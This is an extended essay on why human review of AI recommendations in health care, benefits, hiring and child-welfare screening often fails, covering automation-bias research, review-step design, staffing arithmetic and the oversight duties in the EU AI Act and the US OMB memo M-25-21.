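A reviewer with 200 files and a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each file. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can check 42 files and has no time for the other 158. Even a reviewer who is aware of automation bias may then sign whatever the model recommends.

Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes how review can work at a large American health insurer. The software produces thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, skim the others and approve the batch, and the system stores a name and a time. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the problem, so it is only an illustration. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites better evidence from earlier experiments, in which time pressure and complex tasks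 increased people's over-reliance on decision aids.

In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in a *Lancet* Viewpoint that human oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces their summary. They blame the constraints that clinicians work under, and add that in many poorer countries there are too many patients for continuous human review to be realistic. They also argue that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, is badly placed to detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. This seems right, since such a pattern appears only across many files. The Viewpoint reports no new experiment, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its own reviews have become symbolic.

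Timestamps are the easiest place to look for signs that reviewers aren't reading the files. Reviewers who read them take longer over hard cases than easy ones, so a manager should worry if nearly every review takes the same few seconds, or if 50 approvals are recorded in the same minute. Another warning sign is an override rate that drops whenever the queue grows, since a long queue doesn't make the model more accurate.

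### Nothing to check the answer against

Suppose a fraud model takes a benefit claimant's income from the wrong person's record. The reviewer's screen shows that income and a high fraud score consistent with it. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would approve the model's recommendation, because nothing on the screen contradicts it. To find the mistake, the reviewer needs information the model did not use, such as the claimant's payslips or what the claimant says over the phone.

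An on-screen explanation may not help, because it draws on the same wrong income. Green cites experiments in which explanations failed to improve people's use of predictions, and some in which they made people trust wrong predictions more. But Spatola describes a later Stanford University analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and the person has a good reason to check.

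Reviewers who do have other information may give it too little weight. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider. Some of this research suggests that people do not notice the change.

If reviewers write a hundred reasons in a row for their decisions that mention only facts from the model's screen, they either have no other source or have stopped using it. Access logs can show which, since they record whether anyone opened the underlying file.

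### Overriding costs more than agreeing

A reviewer can also spot the model's error and sign off on it anyway. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. To override it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient is harmed and the doctor's disagreement with the AI is on record.

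Reviewers who expect more trouble from wrongly overriding the model than from wrongly agreeing with it may agree even when they think it is probably wrong. Suppose a reviewer expects one unit of trouble from wrongly agreeing and five from wrongly overriding. If p is the chance that the model is wrong, the expected trouble is p from agreeing and 5 × (1 − p) from overriding. Overriding is therefore less trouble only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the model is wrong will still agree with it, and training them to spot mistakes will change that decision only if it makes them more than 83% sure.

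Reviewers may not be free to use an override button even when the system has one. TechDispatch (2025), an EDPS briefing on human oversight, lists as a common mistake the assumption that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system.

If reviewers override the model much more often in one direction than the other, it may be a sign that extra work is discouraging them. For example, granting a claim against the model's advice might require a form and a supervisor's approval, while refusing one against its advice takes a click. A manager can compare how often reviewers did each before and after the form was introduced. Reviewers may also say that the extra work discourages them if someone asks them anonymously.

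### Overrides that add errors and bias

Reviewers sometimes miss the same cases as the model, and they sometimes override it when it is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system acted as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. Over 1,760 readings, the radiologists missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these. It had correctly flagged the other 13, but the radiologists dismissed the flags.

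Reviewers can also treat groups of people differently when they override a model. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people made predictions with the help of a risk-assessment algorithm. Green reports that the advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudged when to depart from it and showed racial bias in how they used it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced, separately from any effect of the scores themselves.

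The largest experiment on this question comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

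One group of professionals decided alone. A second saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told the second group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic model and the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some professionals overrode the fair model in line with such preferences.

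The professionals did not follow the advice blindly. They followed it in about 55% of choices, and picking between the two applicants at random would have matched it in 50%. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often. Both descriptions can be true, because the overseers gave each model some weight but gave the discriminatory one no less. They also had nothing independent to check the advice against, because the researchers had limited the models to the characteristics that the professionals could see.

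Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that incentives also play a part. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, participants put the company first, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the profession, but their request is reasonable, because an employer that tells its staff to "use judgment" hasn't told them whether they may accept a small expected loss to treat people equally.

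An overall override rate hides this kind of bias. To find it, a deployer has to compare how often reviewers overrode the model for women and men, or for citizens and foreigners, among people who received the same score from the model. The deployer also has to count overrides that helped applicants separately from those that hurt them, because the two can cancel out in the total.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

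Green collected 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He compared them with the evidence on what people can do and concluded that people cannot reliably provide this oversight.

He then argues that the policies do harm, because they let a legislature or court that doubts a tool approve it without resolving that doubt, as long as a human makes the final decision. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court praised such scores for improving decisions, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change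 any.

Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds that the chief and the vendors were more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system. In medicine, Toro-Tobon and colleagues similarly warn that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II also thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

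Green would require agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. He doesn't want the algorithm to decide alone. He says agencies should improve or drop any tool that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable.

Experiments support the first half of the argument, though they more often show that reviewers are unreliable than that they are useless. The second half, that oversight can shield a bad tool from criticism, relies on examples, which show that this happens but not how often. A defender of the mandates could also say that a human decision-maker gives people someone to argue with, which has value even if accuracy stays the same. This defense holds only if the human listens and can change the outcome.

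Some of the law has changed since 2021. Green objected that none of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight, and the ICO's draft guidance now lists criteria for meaningful involvement. His more basic objection still applies, because reviewers can meet those criteria and still make decisions worse, as the careful physicians did in the rehabilitation example.

### Call screeners who corrected the tool

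A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided the best evidence against a sweeping version of Green's first claim. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the child's future risk. The county later discovered that the fault had fed the tool wrong values, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some displayed scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

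After the tool arrived, the workers still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more of the high-scoring ones. They did not follow the tool blindly, however. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and around 30% of the others. Investigators then visited the families, and opened a case in more than half of the underrated reports they looked into, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had therefore picked out families who, in the investigators' judgment, needed services.

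Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault, a modest difference in the right direction. At lower displayed scores, overestimates had little visible effect on what workers did.

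The study is limited because the corrected score is still only a prediction, most of the faulty scores were close to the corrected ones, and the researchers could not vary the conditions to see which ones mattered. The workers also did not need to realise that a score was wrong, because someone who listens to the call, reads the family's records and gives the score moderate weight will respond to danger that is not reflected in the score.

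That habit was possible because these people had the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and the county's own records, which still contained the history that the fault had turned into zeros. They also had time to look at both. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had neither source and saw only the characteristics that the model had used.

The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them only a number, without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that reasons could have exposed the fault or persuaded the screeners that they need not open the records. Reports worth investigating were also common, at nearly half of the total, so the screeners were not looking for rare cases.

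Screeners needed permission to close a "mandatory" report but not to investigate a family with a low score, which may explain why they corrected low scores better than high ones. They probably also fear missing a child in danger more than any other mistake.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that names four conditions for effective human judgment: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The screeners had time and a way to intervene, and needed permission only to close the highest-scoring reports. They knew little about how the tool reached a particular score. Their ability to judge a report without the tool seems to have made up for this, but De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

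## Designing the review step

Whether reviewers can correct a model's errors, as the Allegheny County screeners did, depends largely on how the deployer designs the review step.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

A reviewer can see the model's output from the start, or only after recording a provisional answer. Judging first guards against anchoring.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared clinicians who saw an AI's output as soon as they began reading an animal scan with clinicians who made their own judgment first. Those who saw the output immediately were more at risk of anchoring on it, though the effect was minimal for life-threatening findings. They also felt that the AI made them faster and more confident, and they rated it as more useful than the other group did, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which arrangement is safer.

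*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises other experiments, in which people relied less on wrong AI recommendations when they judged the case before seeing the recommendation. But experts who judged first made less use of the AI's advice even when it was more accurate than they were, and one study found no difference in accuracy between judging first and seeing the recommendation first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a likely reason. Judging first can improve how people rely on a model, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell which cases the model judges better than they do.

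Having reviewers judge a case before they see the model's output therefore suits work in which they are at least as good as the model, or in which wrongly following the model does the most harm. It also takes more time, because the reviewer has to assess every file fully. A deployer that doesn't have time for this could have reviewers judge first in a random tenth of cases, which would at least measure anchoring. The software should lock the provisional answer, and a manager should check that reviewers aren't entering "approve" every time just to reach the output.

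### One reader or two

A second reader catches some of what the first misses, but only if the two work separately. Suppose each reader misses 30% of the model's errors. If their misses are independent, only 9% of the errors get past both. But no reader can catch some errors, such as a wrong income figure that nothing on the screen contradicts. If half of each reader's misses are of this kind, about 18% of the errors still get past both.

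The pair also needs a rule for disagreements. If either reader can overturn the model, and each wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs, the pair wrongly overturns nearly 10%. If both must agree to overturn it, wrong overrides almost disappear, but the pair lets through 51% of the model's errors if their misses are independent. Having a third person settle disagreements avoids both extremes but takes more time.

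In the same number of hours, two people can both read the same 100 files or split 200 files between them. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases and each reader catches 70% of its errors, splitting the files catches 2.8 errors on average. Double reading catches 1.8, even if the two readers miss errors independently. A second reader is therefore a good use of time mainly for cases where the model is unusually likely to be wrong or an error would be unusually harmful. The MASAI breast screening procedure worked roughly this way, with two radiologists reading higher-risk scans and one reading the rest.

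Assigning two reviewers can also weaken the review if each expects the other to do the checking. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they mapped a hiring process with two designated overseers, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification partly addresses this by requiring both people to verify the identification separately.

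### Which cases to review

Suppose the model makes 3,000 recommendations a day and five reviewers work seven hours each, for a total of 2,100 minutes. If they review every recommendation, they have an average of 42 seconds for each one.

An experiment on a much simpler task suggests how little time that is. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants whether an AI had copied the right emissions figure from a table in a company report. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables and judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. A benefit claim or a medical file takes far more reading than one table.

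If a real review takes six minutes, the five reviewers can complete 350 a day, or about 12% of the 3,000 recommendations. The other 2,650 don't get a real review, even if the procedure manual requires one. The deployer has four honest options.

One option is to hire more staff. Reviewing all 3,000 cases takes 18,000 minutes a day, which would require 43 reviewers before allowing for breaks, illness or phone calls to claimants.

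The agency can give the model fewer cases, for example by using it in one benefit programme instead of ten. A variant is to review only the recommendations that would hurt someone. If 300 of the 3,000 recommendations are refusals, reviewing them all takes 1,800 minutes and leaves time to check 50 approvals. The other 2,650 approvals are automated, but those applicants got what they asked for.

An organization can have reviewers check a sample of cases instead of all of them. If a model handles 3,000 cases a day and is wrong in 2% of them, it makes 60 errors a day. A random sample of 350 cases would contain about 7 of those errors, and reviewers who catch 70% of errors would correct about 5. Reviewing the cases in which the model is least confident would correct more errors if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. For example, if the 300 least confident cases contained half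 of the errors, the same reviewers would correct 21 of the 60.

If reviewers see only uncertain cases, the deployer learns nothing about the errors the model makes when it is confident. The 50 reviews left over each day can go to a random sample of the other 2,700 cases, which gives 1,000 files over 20 working days. If careful checking finds 11 errors in them, the error rate among unreviewed cases is about 1.1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6% to 2%. These checks need more care than usual, perhaps with two people reading each file, because every error they miss makes the model look more accurate than it is.

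Finally, the deployer can treat the unreviewed cases as automated decisions and meet the legal conditions for them. It still needs to do this if it reviews a sample of cases, because spot checks are not enough under the ICO's draft guidance.

Reviewers may prefer to check selectively. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, or to learn where the AI was weak and look for points it had wrongly awarded. Their complaint is plausible given how little time they had, but the study collected opinions and did not compare how many errors each strategy found.

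### Learning to defer

Sending uncertain cases to people assumes that people do better on them than the model. The learning-to-defer method tests this assumption by estimating the expected harm from the model's errors on a case, m, and from the human's errors, h. It sends the case to the human only if h + c is less than m, where c is the value of the human's time in the same units.

Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims of three kinds.

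| Kind of claim | Number | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file | 600 | 12 (2%) | 30 (5%) |
| Missing documents | 200 | 40 (20%) | 16 (8%) |
| Irregular earnings | 200 | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) |

The model alone makes 102 errors, and the reviewers alone make 116. A rule based on the model's uncertainty sends the reviewers both kinds of difficult claim, which takes 400 reviews and leaves 98 errors. Learning to defer sends them only the claims with missing documents, for which they can phone the claimant. This takes 200 reviews and leaves 78 errors.

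To build such a rule, the deployer needs a set of cases with known right answers, and for each case the model's output and the decisions of the deployer's reviewers. The set must include enough cases of each kind to estimate both error rates, and the deployer needs a fresh set to test the rule. Reviewers must work under the conditions they will face later, because someone who judges without the model's output in the trial may do worse when a drafted refusal is on the screen.

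Ben-Michael and colleagues derive related rules for when to show a person the model's recommendation and when the person should follow it. Their method is useful when some outcomes are never observed, such as those of applicants a bank refuses.

A deferral rule can fail without any change to the model. If experienced staff leave and their replacements get 25% of the missing-document claims wrong, the total rises to 112 errors, more than the model makes alone. Reviewers who now receive only difficult files may also tire faster than they did in the trial. An updated model or a new kind of claimant can also make the estimates wrong. Once reviewers stop seeing claims with irregular earnings, the office cannot tell whether they have become better than the model at judging those claims unless it keeps sending reviewers a small random share of them.

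The rule also can't send a case to a person for a reason that isn't in its data. For example, a file that contains someone else's income looks complete, so it goes to the model and nobody opens the payslip.

A more basic objection is fairness. Because the rule minimises total harm, claimants with irregular earnings face a 25% error rate and get no human reviewer. This may be the most accurate arrangement available, but they could reasonably ask why the office uses the model for them at all.

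### What the screen shows

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate for the cases under review. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, then tested them on predictions of which only 58.3% were correct. They point out that such a gap can arise in real use when new cases differ from the training cases. A deployer should therefore calculate the figure from its own recent cases. A statement such as "Of 100 flags like this one last quarter, 16 were correct" is also harder to misread than "90% sensitivity".

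Source evidence lets the reviewer check the output, but some errors are harder to catch than others. Beck and colleagues showed participants the whole table and the rules for reading it. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they could detect only by understanding the rules. A benefits screen that places the payslip beside the extracted income should help reviewers catch copying mistakes, but it may do little for a reviewer who doesn't know which earnings count. The participants were not specialists, so trained staff may catch more of the errors that depend on the rules.

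Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record, and they seem to help mainly when they make the advice easier to check. Gaube and colleagues cite one study in which physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from correct advice with explanations, and another in which explanations did not reduce the damage from incorrect advice in hiring. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites evidence that explanations lead users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. A fluent explanation should therefore be tested like any other part of the screen.

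The wording of a model's output also affects reviewers' decisions. MIT News describes an experiment in which participants used advice from a model biased against Black and Muslim people to decide how to respond to emergency calls. The bias strongly influenced their choices when the output was an instruction, such as to call the police, and had less influence when the output only flagged a risk of violence. An insurer could similarly replace "Deny" with "No record of earlier physiotherapy found", which the reviewer can check.

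Software suggestions also draw attention away from what the software leaves blank. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts labelled text with software that suggested some of the labels. They judged the suggestions fairly accurately, but the median expert labelled only 58% of the items without a suggestion, which were the most important ones to label. Experts who worked without any suggestions labelled 74% of those items. A review screen could counter this by prompting the reviewer to search the parts of the file that the model did not use, although the experiment did not test this.

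### Reasons, clicks and forced thinking

Many screens let a reviewer agree with one click but require extra work to disagree. Beck and colleagues tested this by making some participants enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those with the extra work rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the model's mistakes but also made fewer needless changes. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. So the extra work mainly changed which errors people made.

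A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, but participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more of the AI's errors.

Requiring a reason for both accepting and rejecting a suggestion looks more promising. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 university students who had drafted a proposal for a data analysis. Each student received eight AI suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion invented a theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who had to justify every decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who only had to accept or reject them. The students who gave reasons also accepted at least as many of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%).

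That is a large effect from a simple change, but the participants were students revising their own work. The researchers had also deliberately made half of the suggestions flawed, so errors were far more common than most reviewers will see. Many of the written justifications were superficial, and a reviewer who has to write 50 a day may soon be pasting the same sentence. If the requirement adds one minute to a six-minute review, the five reviewers' capacity falls from 350 cases to 300.

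Researchers call measures like these cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick acceptance and make the person think. Other versions delay the output or show it only on request. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome, which matters when someone has to use them all day.

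Forcing does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 150 people who made choices, such as which hotel to book, while talking to a chatbot designed to manipulate them. Without help, they followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A well-timed warning reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that writing a reply helped, and it was too small to show that replying did harm. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

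A deployer can't assume from these results that a text box will make its reviewers more careful. It can test this by giving the box to a randomly chosen half of them and comparing how often each half accepts wrong outputs and rejects right ones. Whatever the test shows, agreeing with an output should take reviewers about as much effort as disagreeing with it.

### Two checklists and the evidence for them

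Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The December 2025 revision predates the Digital Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update the guide after the Omnibus. The guide illustrates its advice with a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive.

For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". In the aid example, an official checks every proposed amount against the family's economic and social information. The guide sets no minimum time per case, so an office could appear to follow it while spending 42 seconds on each family. A deployer should calculate how many staff it needs before adopting the recommendation.

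AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether reviewers notice. In the aid example, it might propose an amount that does not match the family's income, and the official would have to spot the error and enter the right range. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in live work could lead to a wrong decision. The results will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work, since they will know they are being tested, as with the radiologists who missed fewer cancers in a study session than in ordinary work.

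The framework by Gaube and colleagues is more useful for finding out why a review might fail. Its first questions are whether overseers have the right information, can notice the important parts and interpret them correctly. The next are whether they are able to intervene, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and whether intervening is practical given the effort and cost. A benefits office could ask its reviewers these questions about a recent wrong refusal.

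The framework also separates the person who corrects individual outputs from those who watch for patterns and those who enforce legal duties. In its hiring example, a system transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound or non-native English can cause transcription errors that lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager therefore sees a warning about audio quality and transcription errors, and can assess the applicant without using the score. Technicians compare scores across groups, which the manager can't do from one interview.

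Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it exposed gaps in responsibility, but they did not test whether it led to better decisions. AESIA reports no tests of its measures either. Evidence for the individual measures has to come from other research.

| Measure | Recommended by | What tests show |
|---|---|---|
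| A person validates every high-risk case | AESIA | Helps where people are better than the model; often makes results worse where the model is better |
| Forced errors in a test environment | AESIA | Planted errors reveal over-reliance; whether practising on them reduces it is a separate question that AESIA does not test |
| Explanations of the output | Both | Mixed; better when they make checking easier |
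| Warnings about doubtful outputs | Gaube and colleagues | A timely warning reduced compliance in the *AI Watchdog* chatbot experiment |
| Recording both the proposed and the final action | AESIA | No outcome test reported; needed to count overrides |
| A mechanism to stop the system at once | AESIA | No outcome test reported; a deployer can rehearse it |
| Separate roles for single cases, patterns and compliance | Gaube and colleagues | Applied on paper in four fields; no outcome test |

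## Assigning and documenting operator responsibility

It seems fair to divide responsibility according to what each party controls, but laws, professional rules and public blame often divide it differently. Reviewers control only how well they use the time, information and authority that the provider and deployer give them. For example, a deployer can design a review step that allows ten minutes per file and then cut it to three in a busy month. The manager who made the cut is partly responsible for the errors that follow, even though only the reviewer's signature is on the file.

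### What organisations owe the people who oversee

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the main duty on deployers. They must assign oversight of high-risk systems to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules but did not change its wording, according to the July 2026 text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

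The article does not define any of these terms, so the deployer has to decide what they require. For a benefits reviewer, competence presumably means being able to decide a claim correctly without the model. Training should cover the particular system, including the claims it handles badly. Authority means the reviewer can change a decision without asking a superior. Support is the vaguest term and probably the most expensive to provide, because it could include enough time, access to the underlying file and a colleague to consult.

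Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own staff. Article 26 places all of these duties on the organisation, not on an employee who oversees the system. A doctor who runs her own practice and buys a high-risk system is both deployer and overseer, so she would have to provide herself with the necessary support.

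IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof that they comply with Article 26(2). A chart of who reports to whom can't show whether a reviewer understands the output or has time to open the file.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memo that OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", and the training must be specific to the system and its use. Unlike Article 26(2), the memo requires assessment, though it sets no pass mark and lets each agency decide how often to train operators.

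The memo also requires an official to sign to accept the system's risk before deployment, after someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has reviewed its impact assessment. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the programme's outcome. If the system later harms people, an investigator can ask that official why they accepted the risk and ask the operator about the individual case.

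Many of these practices began under the previous administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memos to the same decade of advocacy. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from deployment. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. These are the agencies' own reports, so a completed field does not prove that the training works.

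The memo was still in force in late August 2026, when the head of the federal personnel office issued guidance on applying it to recruitment. Kupor (2026) says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the record and reaches a conclusion from it, so the use is not high-impact. If officials simply ratify the output, the use is high-impact despite the review step.

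The memo requires agencies to train and assess operators only for high-impact uses, so an agency that avoids the high-impact label by relying on its officials' independent judgment also avoids the duty to train and test those officials. Kupor expects agencies that use AI to screen applications to check its accuracy by sampling, but this tests the tool, not the officials. A sensible agency would test the officials too, because the exemption depends on their independent judgment.

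Professional rules put more of the responsibility on the individual. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The US Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position in 2024 and expects doctors to be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI recommendation. Such bodies license doctors, so they can't discipline a software company or an insurer's claims department. A physician who signs denials without reading them may therefore face a disciplinary hearing even if her employer set the pace. The threat of discipline also gives her a strong reason to refuse that pace, one that a benefits officer or recruiter without a licence may lack.

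### Who has to counter automation bias

The AI Act assigns the duty on automation bias to the provider, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) compares this division with the causes of the bias that psychologists have found. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls training, workload and the working environment, and can act on fatigue. But Article 14, which requires systems to enable awareness of the bias, addresses only providers, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention it.

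Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers nevertheless share the duty, because Article 26(2) requires "necessary" training and support, and Article 14 helps determine what is necessary. This reading is plausible, as they say, but a deployer could answer that the legislature mentioned automation bias only for providers and could have done the same for deployers.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will only give a notice about the bias. A more ambitious provider might design the system to make overseers doubt its outputs. That could reduce over-reliance, but if overseers then rejected correct outputs, the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences.

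Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than supply a warning, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. In their view, a reviewer's automation bias could therefore be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. A court would then need proof of the bias, which a single bad decision rarely provides.

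Some invented figures show why. Suppose that careful reviewers approve 20% of the model's wrong recommendations, over-reliant reviewers approve 60%, and one reviewer in five is over-reliant. If all we know about a reviewer is that she approved one wrong recommendation, the chance that she is over-reliant rises from 20% to 43%. If she approved six out of ten wrong recommendations, the chance is about 92%. Even that record doesn't show that over-reliance caused the particular error before the court, because careful reviewers make some of the same errors.

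An expert could rerun the review as an experiment, but this would be slow and expensive. There is no accepted test for automation bias that a court could use instead. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the most practical evidence is an expert's opinion on the conditions of the review, based on documents such as the instructions and the timestamps of decisions.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to check them against. In one example, the provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who lets this stand may have trusted the system too much, or may have looked at the candidates and judged the result fair. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the question, and with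 so few candidates, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

The AI Act has a gap similar to the one in the US memo. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that certain systems in sensitive fields are not high-risk, for example because they only support a human assessment. The person the system supports can still rely on it too much, but Article 14 no longer applies. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check the safeguards against automation bias before they claim this exemption.

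They also want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers responsible. They suggest that the best measure might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators will require this, because of the cost. A deployer can run such tests without waiting for a standard. If it tests reviewers on files with known answers, it will have the repeated observations that a court usually lacks.

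### The responsibility document

A deployer can record the division of duties on one page for each reviewer. The entries below cover the terms of Article 26(2) of the AI Act and add the facts an investigator would need, though neither the Act nor M-25-21 prescribes this form. The example is for a physician who reviews an insurer's proposed denials of rehabilitation.

| Field | Entry for this reviewer | What happens if it is missing |
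|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Denials of extended inpatient rehabilitation that the model recommends; no approvals, appeals or other treatments | The insurer can blame her for decisions she never saw |
| Named role | Physician reviewer for rehabilitation: Dr R. Moss | Each colleague assumes that another one checked |
| Authority to override and stop | Can approve any request alone; can hold all denials of this kind until the medical director responds | She can see an error without being able to prevent it |
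| Information available | Full clinical record, treating doctor's request, model's reasons, and its error rate on similar files last quarter; can phone the treating doctor | She may have nothing that would contradict a wrong output |
| Time allowed | 20 minutes per file on average, and at most 20 files a day | The queue can grow until she has time only to sign |
| Training and test result | Course on this version, September 2026; caught 8 of 10 wrong recommendations and overturned 2 of 30 right ones | Nobody knows whether she can find the model's errors |
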